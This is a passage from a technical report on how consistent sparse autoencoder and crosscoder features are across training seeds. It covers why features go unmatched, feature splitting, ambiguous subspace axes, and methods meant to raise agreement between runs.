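Crosscoders and universal SAEs avoid matching by learning a single feature set for several models. In a simple crosscoder for models A and B, both activation vectors contribute to one list of feature activations, and each model has its own decoder:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{A} x^A + W_{enc}^{B} x^B + b\big), \qquad \hat{x}^A = W_{dec}^{A} f + b^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W_{dec}^{B} f + b^B$$

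A feature counts as shared if its decoder vector is long in both model A and model B, and as specific to A if its decoder vector is close to zero in B. A universal SAE also uses one set of features for all models, but it can compute the feature values from one model's activations and use them to reconstruct the other models' activations.

Joint training can find candidates for shared features, but it can't independently confirm that they are universal. A crosscoder feature has only one activation per token, so its activations in models A and B agree by construction. The loss also rewards sharing. Suppose A has a feature for French text and B has one for accented letters. The two are often active together, so a crosscoder could merge them and use one active feature instead of two, with slightly worse reconstruction. The merged feature would look shared, although neither model has quite that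 feature on its own.

Wang and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which a crosscoder learns separate features for a concept that both models represent. This may happen if the models respond most strongly to different examples of the concept. Researchers can check for both errors by looking for the same feature in SAEs trained separately on each model, and by removing it from each model to see whether the same predictions change.

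## What are the features that fail to reappear?

When two SAEs differ only in their seeds, each has features with no counterpart in the other. An unmatched feature may be noise, an accident of one training run that represents nothing in the model. It may be a real feature that the other run missed. The other run may have split it into several narrower features. Or both runs may cover the same part of activation space with different axes, so that single features don't correspond although the groups do. These explanations predict different things:

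| Explanation | In further runs | Effect on reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | It almost never reappears | Removing it makes little difference |
| Missed by one run | It reappears in some runs | Adding it to an SAE that lacks it helps |
| Splitting | It reappears where the concept is divided the same way | Several features in the other set together do its work |
| Different axes | It rarely reappears | A group of features in the other set spans the same directions |

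### How often a feature comes back

It takes more than two runs to tell whether an unmatched feature is noise or a real feature that the other run missed. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia-160M experiment, about 40% of the features that had no match in a single comparison had a counterpart in at least one of seven additional SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues used their 96 GPT-2 SAEs to estimate a reappearance probability for each feature. They took one SAE as the anchor and counted how many of the other $N = 95$ contained a match:

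$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)},\, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder vector of the anchor's feature $i$, and $e_j^{(k)}$ is the decoder vector of feature $j$ in run $k$. The term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A feature with a match in 38 of the 95 runs has a probability of 0.4. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

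The average probability that a feature reappears is about 0.75, so roughly 25% of features fail to reappear in a typical comparison of two runs. Unstable features are about 10% of the total, so they can account for at most 10 of those 25 percentage points. Stable features make up 52%, and each is missing from at most 5% of runs, so they can account for fewer than 3 points. At least half of the failures in a typical comparison must therefore involve features that do come back in other runs (a new calculation). Some of these features may only appear to be missing, because a feature whose best match has a cosine close to the 0.7 threshold can pass in one run and fail in the next.

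### Explanations of unmatched features

Paulo and Belrose scored a language model's explanations of every feature in two SAEs of 32,768 features. The average score was 0.72. A quarter of the explanations scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. Features found in more of the nine SAEs had higher scores on average, but a significant fraction of features found in only one SAE also scored well.

One unmatched feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The matching algorithm paired it with a feature in the other SAE that responds to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Another unmatched feature responds to definite articles and similar words in legal text, and its explanation scored 0.91. Its partner responds to punctuation and short connecting words, and their similarity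 was 0.27. Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs because the unmatched feature's explanation scored well and its partner's scored poorly. The examples show that well-explained features can be missing from another run, but not that this is common.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable features in GPT-2 had higher explanation scores and were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a perfect score. The two groups also respond to different kinds of text. Among explanations that scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tro", while a typical stable one responds to reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". The difference is clear enough that GPT-5, after reading 100 labelled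 explanations, sorted another 100 into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

A feature that has a good explanation can still be noise. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features could still have high explanation scores, but few were stable.

### Removing and pooling features

To measure what unstable features contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of setting unstable and stable features to zero. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable features still barely changed the variance explained, while removing a quarter as many stable ones lowered it substantially. The result was similar for how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when the reconstruction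 replaced its own activations.

Noise would have this small effect, but so would real features that activate weakly. A second experiment helps separate the two. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, leaving out any with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to a feature already in the pool. They then built new SAEs of the usual 16,384 features, starting from the pooled features with the highest reappearance probabilities, those with the lowest, or a random selection. They trained each new SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

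The SAE built from the most reproducible features explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The SAE built from the least reproducible features did worse than one given the same brief training from random weights. Compared with an ordinary SAE, the most reproducible selection raised the average explanation score from 0.818 to 0.850 and accuracy in single-feature probing from 0.656 to 0.673. Its scores on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell slightly, but these are the two tests Chanin advises against.

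The pool also provides evidence that individual runs miss real features. In one example, all 16,384 features selected as most reproducible had a reappearance probability of roughly 0.3 or more. An ordinary SAE has the same number of features, but about a tenth of them almost never reappear, so it can't contain all the selected features. The pool may overstate the number of missing features if it includes two versions of the same feature with a cosine similarity just below 0.7.

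The brief training lowered the reappearance probability of some selected features. Training changes features to reduce the loss, so some of the less reproducible directions must be useful for reconstruction. This counts against the idea that unstable features are only noise.

### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a larger set replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found one feature for base64 text in an SAE and three in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. If larger sets did nothing but split features, smaller sets would cover all the same concepts, though less finely.

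In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. To test completeness, they used stitching, which moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Adding a feature improves reconstruction if the smaller SAE lacks the information that the feature carries, and worsens it if the smaller SAE already has that information, because the SAE then adds the same contribution twice.

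In one experiment, features from a larger GPT-2 SAE (1,536 features) were added to a smaller one (768 features). Features whose highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve reconstruction, and those above 0.7 tended to harm it. Adding all 657 features below the threshold reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's (2.22 compared with 2.72), so these features account for roughly half of the gap. One of them responds to "make sure". On text where it is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE therefore misses some information that the larger one captures, in addition to having coarser features.

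The boundary between new and redundant features varied between models. For two SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, it was near a cosine of 0.4. A feature with a best cosine of 0.5 would fail the usual test for a match, even though the other SAE already covers most of what it contributes.

To test whether features are indivisible, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 features and the meta-SAE had 2,304, with about four active for each decoder vector. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

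The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each part's direction with that of the nearest feature in that SAE, then retraining the meta-SAE's encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Many features in a large set are therefore at least partly combinations of features that a smaller set contains separately, although the meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained.

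Sparsity encourages such combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations, so that a blue square activates only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and contribute equally, the combined feature has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just above the usual threshold. A combination of three equal, perpendicular parts has a cosine of 0.58 with each part, so it would count as unmatched even though it contains no new direction.

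Splitting could also cause two SAEs of the same size to disagree. With room for seven features, one run might add "blue square" to the six basic features, and another might add "red circle". But in the GPT-2 ReLU SAEs that Leask and colleagues compared, size mattered far more than the seed. They found that 94% of features had a match of at least 0.7 between SAEs of the same size, compared with 57% when they matched the set of 1,536 features to the set of 768.

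TopK SAEs depend more on the seed, so they would be a better place to look for splits between runs of the same size. Li describes two ways to look for them in image models. One adds features from the second SAE one at a time, up to eight, to reproduce what a feature in the first SAE contributes. The other fits a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features.

### Different axes for the same subspace

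Suppose one run learns two features at 0 and 90 degrees in a plane, and another learns two at 45 and 135 degrees. Either pair can describe any point in the plane if the weights may be negative, but each feature's highest cosine similarity to any feature from the other run is only cos 45° ≈ 0.71.

That barely passes the usual threshold of 0.7. With three dimensions, the match can fail completely. Suppose the first run's features lie along the three coordinate axes, and the second run learns

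$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right), \quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

These vectors are also perpendicular to one another and span the same space, but no feature has a best cosine above 0.67. A test that matches single features would find no agreement.

To see whether unstable features fit this pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues first measured how many dimensions they occupy. The singular values $\sigma_k$ of a group's decoder vectors measure how far the group extends along each of its main directions. The effective rank turns them into a number of dimensions:

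$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

A group of features with two equal singular values has an effective rank of 2, while a group with values of 3 and 1 has an effective rank of about 1.75 because it extends mostly in one direction. In groups of equal size, unstable features had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% to 81% for stable ones. Unstable features thus occupy a smaller part of the space, though it still has about 450 to 500 dimensions.

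Unstable features also lie in a similar region from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise one run's unstable features from their decoder vectors, and it worked almost as well on other runs. Under the strictest definition of "unstable", it reached an F1 score of about 0.73, compared with less than 0.2 for flagging every feature. F1 combines the share of flagged features that are truly unstable with the share of unstable features that the classifier flags.

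They also measured how much of one run's unstable group lies in the main directions of another's:

$$\mathrm{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\lVert P_a(r)\, X_s \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s \rVert_F^2}$$

The columns of $X_s$ are the decoder vectors of the unstable features in run $s$, and $P_a(r)$ projects them onto the $r$ main directions of the unstable features in run $a$. $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. For the two pairs of axes in the plane, the score with $r = 2$ is 1, even though the best cosine is 0.71. In GPT-2, the main directions from one run captured nearly as much of another run's unstable features as the other run's own main directions did.

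This last result needs a baseline. A random subspace of $r$ dimensions captures $r/768$ of the total on average, which is 59% for $r = 450$. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the score between runs with the score within a run, not with random subspaces. Random subspaces would still be a lenient control, because two SAEs that fit noise may both learn the directions in which activations vary most. A stricter control would be SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the activations, which Li uses to check matches between single features. The classifier is better evidence for a shared region, because it must distinguish unstable features from the others.

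Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable features may lie in directions that have little weight in the training loss. When they increased the weight of low-variance directions, fewer features were unstable, but reconstruction became substantially worse.

### A test with a known plane

Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dataset to test whether a shared subspace can make features unstable. Of its 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 point in general directions and 20 lie in a single plane. Each activation vector is the sum of eight features. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the 20 features violate the spark condition, and two runs are not guaranteed to find the same ones. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly with every seed. Features from the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the subspaces they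 spanned were clearly more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

Different axes alone can't explain such a low probability. A quarter of all directions in a plane have a cosine of at least 0.7 with any given feature in it. If each run placed 20 features in the plane at random angles, 99.7% of them would have a match that close in another run. With only five per run, 77% would (both percentages were calculated for this report). Many of the learned features must therefore point partly out of the plane or be missing.

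A further check by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that the SAEs represented the plane poorly. They took examples with exactly one active unstable feature, added the reconstruction error to that feature's decoder vector, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were closer to the true features than the learned features were, so some of the missing information was in the reconstruction error. The synthetic test shows that a crowded subspace is enough to make features unstable, but the instability comes from both ambiguous axes and incomplete recovery.

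### Concepts with several dimensions

Language models may contain many such subspaces, because some concepts don't fit on a single line. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the days of the week in a loop and colours on a curved surface, shapes the paper calls manifolds. Moving the model's activations from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" changed its predictions smoothly, so the shapes affect what the model does.

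An SAE can represent a manifold with a small group of features that together span its subspace, or with local features that each cover one part, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. In either case, runs can differ, since they can use different axes for the spanning group or different boundaries between tiles. Bhalla and colleagues argue that SAEs trained with different seeds may learn different features because each run finds a different but equally valid solution.

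Five kinds of SAE trained on layer 19 of the model learned a mixture of the two solutions. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more features than the manifold has dimensions. Among the features that represented years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. These experiments support the claim that several solutions are possible, but because they compared kinds of SAE rather than seeds, they don't show that different runs arrive at different solutions.

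Tiling also doesn't always prevent a match. If two runs each place eight evenly spaced features around a circle, every feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with its closest match in the other run, however the two sets are rotated. With three features each, that similarity can fall to 0.5. Coarse tilings and manifolds with more dimensions are therefore more likely to produce unmatched features.

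### Which explanation fits best?

No single explanation fits all unmatched features. Most features that go unmatched in any one comparison of the GPT-2 SAEs reappear elsewhere, so the best explanation for these is that one run missed them or that their similarity was just below the threshold. Feature splitting clearly occurs between sets of different sizes, but little direct evidence shows that it causes much of the disagreement between sets of the same size.

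Ambiguous axes explain more than noise does about the roughly 10% of features that almost never reappear. Different runs place these features in the same region, and their directions are useful for reconstruction, neither of which would obviously result from pure noise. The features' explanations also fit with ambiguous axes. Words' spellings vary in many ways, and an SAE has to group them somehow. One unstable feature responds to words that start with "wa", "por" or "po", and there is no particular reason for another run to produce the same group. But Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises from ambiguous axes, and some may still be noise.

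### What a subspace metric adds and loses

If axes are ambiguous, a metric for whole subspaces can detect agreement that matching single features misses. One such metric is the overlap used in *Keep It CALM* (2026), a paper about image generation:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(U, V) = \frac{1}{k} \lVert U^\top V \rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $U$ are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the first subspace, and those of $V$ do the same for the second. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and averages $k/d$ for random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space. For the two pairs of axes in the plane, all four entries of $U^\top V$ are 0.71 or −0.71. Their squares add up to 2, so the overlap is 1. Two random planes in 768 dimensions have an average overlap of 0.003.

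Subspace metrics can't usefully compare whole dictionaries, because 16,384 features usually span all 768 dimensions, which makes the overlap 1 whatever the features are. Researchers have to select a group of features or keep only the main directions. For example, *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) compares the 256 main directions of two feature sets in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where the overlap expected by chance is 0.07 and rises as more directions are kept.

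Selecting the right group is difficult too. Gerasimov and colleagues needed many runs to identify the unstable features. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of finding the groups of features that represent colours, days and temperature. Grouping features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors failed, as did grouping them by the correlation between their activations. They got much clearer groups by measuring how often one feature is active when another is active, and by using a statistical model of which features tend to be active together or exclude each other.

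The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that broad clusters of related features may be more consistent across seeds than single features. But researchers usually explain and edit features one at a time, and a subspace metric doesn't show which feature in one run corresponds to which in another, or measure when features are active. In the plane, an explanation written for the feature at 0 degrees might not fit the feature at 45 degrees or the one at 135, even though the overlap is 1.

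## Does higher consistency mean better features?

A procedure that returned the same 16,384 random directions on every run, without using the language model, would score an MMCS and a PW-MCC of 1, but its features would contain no information about the model. Requiring decent reconstruction as well doesn't exclude such cases. The frozen-decoder SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tested kept its random decoder vectors and still explained 57% of the variance. If every run began with the same random decoder, those vectors would agree perfectly too.

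Principal component analysis (PCA) is a less artificial example. It finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, and these reconstruct the activations with the smallest squared error possible for that number of directions. PCA doesn't depend on a seed, so repeated runs on the same data give the same components. But almost every component is active on almost every input, so PCA doesn't break an activation into a few parts that a person could interpret.

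Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean poor features, either. In synthetic tests by Song and colleagues, SAEs with too many features recovered the true features well but agreed less with each other.

### A shared starting point

Agreement between two runs is informative only if they could have disagreed, and a shared seed makes disagreement less likely. Paulo and Belrose are therefore cautious about the matches that Balagansky and colleagues (2024) found between adjacent layers in Gemma Scope, where every SAE had the same seed.

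If two SAEs of the same size share a seed, feature 7 starts out pointing in the same direction in both. Suppose training then turns each copy by 30 degrees, in unrelated directions. In a high-dimensional space, the cosine between them is then about cos² 30° = 0.75, which passes the usual threshold of 0.7 even though training gave the two features nothing in common. Turns this small are realistic, since Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen decoder explained 79% of the variance even though none of its vectors could turn by more than 37 degrees.

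Comparing feature numbers is a simple way to check whether two SAEs started from the same initialization. If their initializations are unrelated, one-to-one matching should pair only about one feature with the feature of the same number, because a random shuffle leaves one item in its original place on average, however many items there are. Hundreds of such pairs would reveal a common initialization. The matches could still be real, because adjacent layers have similar activations and may well share features. To find out whether they are, researchers would have to retrain one of the SAEs from a new seed.

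### Should consistency be a standard?

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely, partly because many methods already assume it. Moving features between SAEs, for example, makes sense only if the features are stable enough to match. They also describe a case where someone trains an SAE on private text and publishes only the features and their explanations, so outsiders can't check the data. If a feature recurs across training runs, that is then some evidence that it is more than an accident of training.

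Paulo and Belrose are responding to a more ambitious hope, that SAEs could list every feature in a model and so help verify safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. This hope seems to depend on a network having one objective decomposition into features. Because their SAEs learned different sets of features, Paulo and Belrose prefer to treat an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing activation space into categories, which can be divided further. On that view, two SAEs can divide the space differently and both be useful.

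Song and colleagues have moderated their position. In the 2025 preprint, they call consistency a prerequisite for the scientific validity and practical utility of features, and want it to become an "essential evaluation criterion". In the 2026 version, they ask for it as a "standard evaluation axis" alongside reconstruction and sparsity, mainly for people who develop, benchmark or share SAEs. In their experience, two or three runs are usually enough. They say that someone using an SAE for a single applied study may do better to use the compute for longer training, but should then acknowledge the missing check as a limitation. They also warn that highly consistent features can still lead to plausible but unfaithful explanations. In the conclusion, they still call high consistency a "necessary standard", which is a stronger claim than they make in the rest of the paper.

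In both versions, Song and colleagues reply to Paulo and Belrose that a useful decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable, and that their own PW-MCC of about 0.80 shows high stability is attainable. They accept that features from a single run are valuable for exploration, but want claims about causes or safety to rest on measured stability. Some researchers object that circuits, the larger mechanisms built from features, matter more than individual features. Song and colleagues respond that a circuit is hard to validate if its components change from run to run.

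Paulo and Belrose had already found, however, that some features with no counterpart in another run have excellent explanations, so discarding every inconsistent feature would lose some that people can understand. Larger SAEs also overlapped less in their experiments, though one might expect more overlap if larger SAEs were approaching a complete list of features.

Paulo and Belrose measured consistency themselves, and this reply is not an argument against reporting it. The two sides disagree about whether the remaining differences between runs are a fault that better training will remove or a sign that no single correct decomposition exists. Even in Gerasimov and colleagues' longest training runs, some features almost never reappeared. For those features, the evidence so far supports Paulo and Belrose's view, although a different training method might still find a unique decomposition.

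### Do other measures improve with consistency?

Reconstruction and consistency don't improve together, at least over the course of training, as they should tend to if consistency were a good substitute for quality. Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, when agreement between seeds was still indistinguishable from chance, so stopping there would have produced features that depended almost entirely on the seed. For TopK SAEs, MMCS then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, 2.44 times its chance baseline of about 0.30.

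Some comparisons between SAEs may therefore measure how fast they train. On Pythia-410M, Liu found an apparent maximum dictionary size for stable features. With enough training this limit disappeared, and dictionaries of very different sizes all reached a stability of 4.3 to 4.7 times chance.

MMCS can also rise for reasons unrelated to learning. When Liu reinitialised dead features during training, a common technique called resampling, MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and later fell below the level reached without resampling. Liu calls this "phantom consistency". The jump may occur because resampling often points dead features towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. If resampling selects the same inputs in two runs, the resampled features will match before either SAE has learned anything from those inputs. This is especially likely in a small task, such as one where the transformer's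 inputs are pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, because there are only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs.

Ghosh and colleagues made a broader comparison, running the SAEBench tests as well as matching features. The table compares their Gemma-2-2B SAEs with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The third column gives the share of features for which encoder and decoder matching choose the same counterpart. The last column gives the share that also have both cosine similarities above 0.7.

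| SAE | Training tokens | Same counterpart | Shared feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Training on more data made BatchTopK SAEs more alike, increasing the share in the last column thirteenfold, but it did not reliably improve their other scores. In several settings, automated explanation scores were higher with less data. SAEs trained on less data also often did better than the reference on feature absorption, and the RAVEL score had no steady trend. The tests may have missed small improvements, since Chanin's audit found several SAEBench tests too noisy to detect them.

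The percentages in the table may overestimate agreement between different seeds. Ghosh and colleagues describe three pairs of matched ReLU features, and in two of them both features have the same number (2782 and 1507). If the SAEs had unrelated starting weights, the odds of this would be less than one in ten million, so they probably shared a starting point. The two features numbered 2782 have an average cosine below 0.2. According to their explanations, the one in the SAE trained on 5 million tokens responds to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while the one in the reference responds to mathematical formatting. They may have been matched only because of the shared starting point. Any such effect would be greatest in the third column, which has no minimum similarity.

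The reference SAE isn't a standard of correctness either. A second SAE trained on 500 million tokens with a different seed would also not match it fully, and its score would show how much of the gap comes from having less data.

### A physics network with unstable features

In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) claim that an important property of features can be stable even when the features are not. They studied physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation by reducing how much their output violates it. For each of six equations, they trained three networks from different seeds and then three SAEs on each network. Each SAE had 512 features for 128-dimensional activations.

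The SAEs hardly agreed. After one-to-one matching, their features had a mean cosine similarity of 0.353, and only 1.5% had a match above 0.7. Random directions in 128 dimensions would score about 0.25. If the features occupied only 64 of those dimensions, the chance score would be about 0.35, the same as the measured mean (both chance scores are new calculations). The mean is therefore weak evidence of any agreement, although chance can't explain the few matches above 0.7.

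Patil and colleagues then removed individual features and measured how the network's solution changed across space and time. On average, 80% of the change fell within 32% of the domain, compared with 59% of the domain when they removed PCA components. They report that this localisation varied little between seeds, and conclude that it is a property of the network rather than of any particular SAE.

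Their experiment doesn't test that conclusion well. The localisation result is across seeds of the physics networks, whereas the low cosine is across seeds of the SAEs. The published procedure measures effects with only the first of each network's three SAEs, so it can't show whether another SAE would give the same localisation.

Patil and colleagues also compared features that match a physical quantity with other features of similar average activation. By their definition of the difference, the other features had more localised effects for four of the six equations. Localisation may therefore be common among SAE features whether or not they match a physical quantity. Average localisation could still be stable across SAE seeds even if the seeds learned different features, just as two random samples of people can have the same average height with no one in common. In that case, localisation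 would describe the SAEs' features as a group and would not make any single feature more trustworthy.

### Ranking methods and ranking features

Song and colleagues measured PW-MCC for seven kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,536 features and two seeds. TopK scored highest at 0.79, while Matryoshka scored 0.58, close to the standard ReLU SAE's 0.57. Yet in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs were notably good at avoiding absorption and separating concepts. The two studies trained their SAEs separately, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that choosing the most consistent method could mean rejecting one that represents concepts more cleanly.

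The ranking also changes with the language model. JumpReLU SAEs scored about 0.50 on Pythia-160M, close to the standard ReLU SAE, but 0.74 on Gemma-2-2B. A consistency score describes a method applied to a particular model with particular settings.

Consistency seems more useful for deciding which features of an SAE to examine first than for deciding which kind of SAE to train. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, stable features contributed far more to reconstruction than unstable ones and had better explanations.

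### Training SAEs to agree

Marks and colleagues (2024) tried to increase consistency directly with mutual feature regularisation, which trains several SAEs in parallel and rewards them for learning similar features. They reasoned that features found by several SAEs are more likely to reflect something real in the input. According to Paulo and Belrose, Marks and colleagues found that aligning two seeds this way could improve TopK SAEs. In their preprint, Song and colleagues object that the method treats inconsistency without addressing its causes.

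Agreement between SAEs trained in this way is no longer independent evidence of feature quality, because the training loss rewards agreement. With a strong enough reward, the SAEs could agree on almost anything. A fairer test would be to train two groups of SAEs separately, with different seeds, and compare an SAE from one group with an SAE from the other.

Archetypal SAEs, from Fel and colleagues (2025), restrict the possible features instead. Each decoder vector $d_i$ must be a weighted average of real activation vectors $x_j$:

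$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

Every run on the same data is restricted to the same limited region, so the seed has less influence. Song and colleagues caution that such constraints may increase stability but reduce representational power.

Suppose, for example, that three true features lie along the coordinate axes, and exactly two are active at a time with equal strength. The activation vectors are then (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). No weighted average of these vectors points along (1, 0, 0). The closest direction is (2, 1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.82 with the true feature. Every run could agree on (2, 1, 1) and so make the same error. Fel and colleagues also propose a relaxed version that allows small departures from the weighted averages, which would reduce this error.

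Weight regularisation is simpler. Jedryszek and Crook, in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add a penalty on the SAE's squared weights to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_w \big( \lVert W_{enc} \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_{dec} \rVert_F^2 \big)$$

In their language-model experiments, every decoder vector has length one, so the second part of the penalty is constant and the penalty shrinks only the encoder weights. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M from three seeds. Among features that were still alive, the penalty raised the share that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict rule from less than 2% to about 35%.

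With *k* = 40, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features were still alive after training with the penalty. If 35% of those are shared, that is about 600 features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. So although the share rose more than seventeenfold, the number of shared features may have only doubled. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might learn similar ones. They leave that comparison to future work.

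The SAEs without the penalty were also unusually inconsistent. Fewer than 10% of their features had a decoder match above 0.7. Lim and colleagues, using the same layer of nearly the same model, found matches in both other runs for 64% of features. The penalty might help less with SAEs that are already consistent.

In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, the penalty's effect depended on the metric. It raised the strictly shared portion of living features from 1.7% to 22.5% but lowered the mean best cosine over all features from 0.48 to 0.39. Dead features may account for some of that fall, since the mean includes them.

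Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering by adding a feature's decoder vector to the model's activations while it generated text. A language model judged whether the output had moved towards the concept in the feature's explanation. They sampled 300 living features from each SAE and tried each explained feature on three prompts. Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 attempts (6.3%) without the penalty and 72 of 555 (13.0%) with it.

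The second group is smaller because 115 of its 300 features had no valid explanation, so the researchers did not steer them. If they had steered these features and every attempt had failed, the success rate would have been 72 of 900, or 8.0%, which could easily differ from 6.3% by chance. The doubling therefore applies only to features that have an explanation. Among these, average explanation scores were about the same with and without the penalty. The scores predicted steering success slightly better with the penalty, with a rank correlation of 0.144 instead of 0.060.

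The penalty did not appear to make SAEs worse overall. Regularised SAEs were often among the best on a combination of SAEBench scores that included loss recovered and sparse probing.

Jedryszek and Crook describe a related method in which Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) train an SAE repeatedly, each time keeping the features that contribute most to next-token predictions and freezing their encoder vectors for the next round. Of 65,000 features, a core of 197 persisted. Freezing guarantees that an encoder vector lasts through the next round, so its persistence is weaker evidence than rediscovery from a new seed would be. The stronger evidence is that the feature repeatedly ranked among the most important for prediction.

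### Describing, steering and finding true units

Consistency is helpful for describing a model, but often unnecessary. To show that a model represents abbreviated country names in legal citations, a researcher needs only one feature from one run, if it is active on the right text and removing it has the expected effect. Consistency matters more for claims about absence. A feature that appears in 30% of runs is missing from any single run 70% of the time, and from all of ten independent runs about 3% of the time. A feature's absence from one SAE is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. A safety audit that relies on a complete list of features would need many runs, and even those might not be enough.

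Keeping only consistent features could also distort the description, because rare features tend to agree less between runs. Song and colleagues warn that researchers could therefore overlook features for minority groups or low-resource languages.

Steering depends even less on consistency, since one can measure a feature's effect directly and keep using the same SAE. A feature that recurs in every run may still be useless for steering if adding it to the activations doesn't change the output as intended. Consistency matters when a team replaces its SAE and wants to keep its old steering results. Even then, a match at 0.7 is not enough, since many of the matched features in Li's experiments had different effects on the output.

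A method must be consistent to support the claim that it has found a model's true units. If a model has a single correct set of features and the method reliably recovers it, separate training runs must return the same set when the SAEs are the right size. Persistent disagreement between well-trained SAEs is evidence against the claim, unless the SAEs are too large or too small.

Agreement between SAEs is not enough to establish that they have found the units the model uses. Features can recur because of regularities in the text, and SAEs find features with good explanations even in networks with random weights. Dictionary size is a further problem, because the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues compared agreed much better between seeds than between sizes. SAEs of one size can therefore learn nearly the same features from every seed while SAEs of another size learn different ones, and we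 can't tell from agreement between seeds which set, if either, contains those units.
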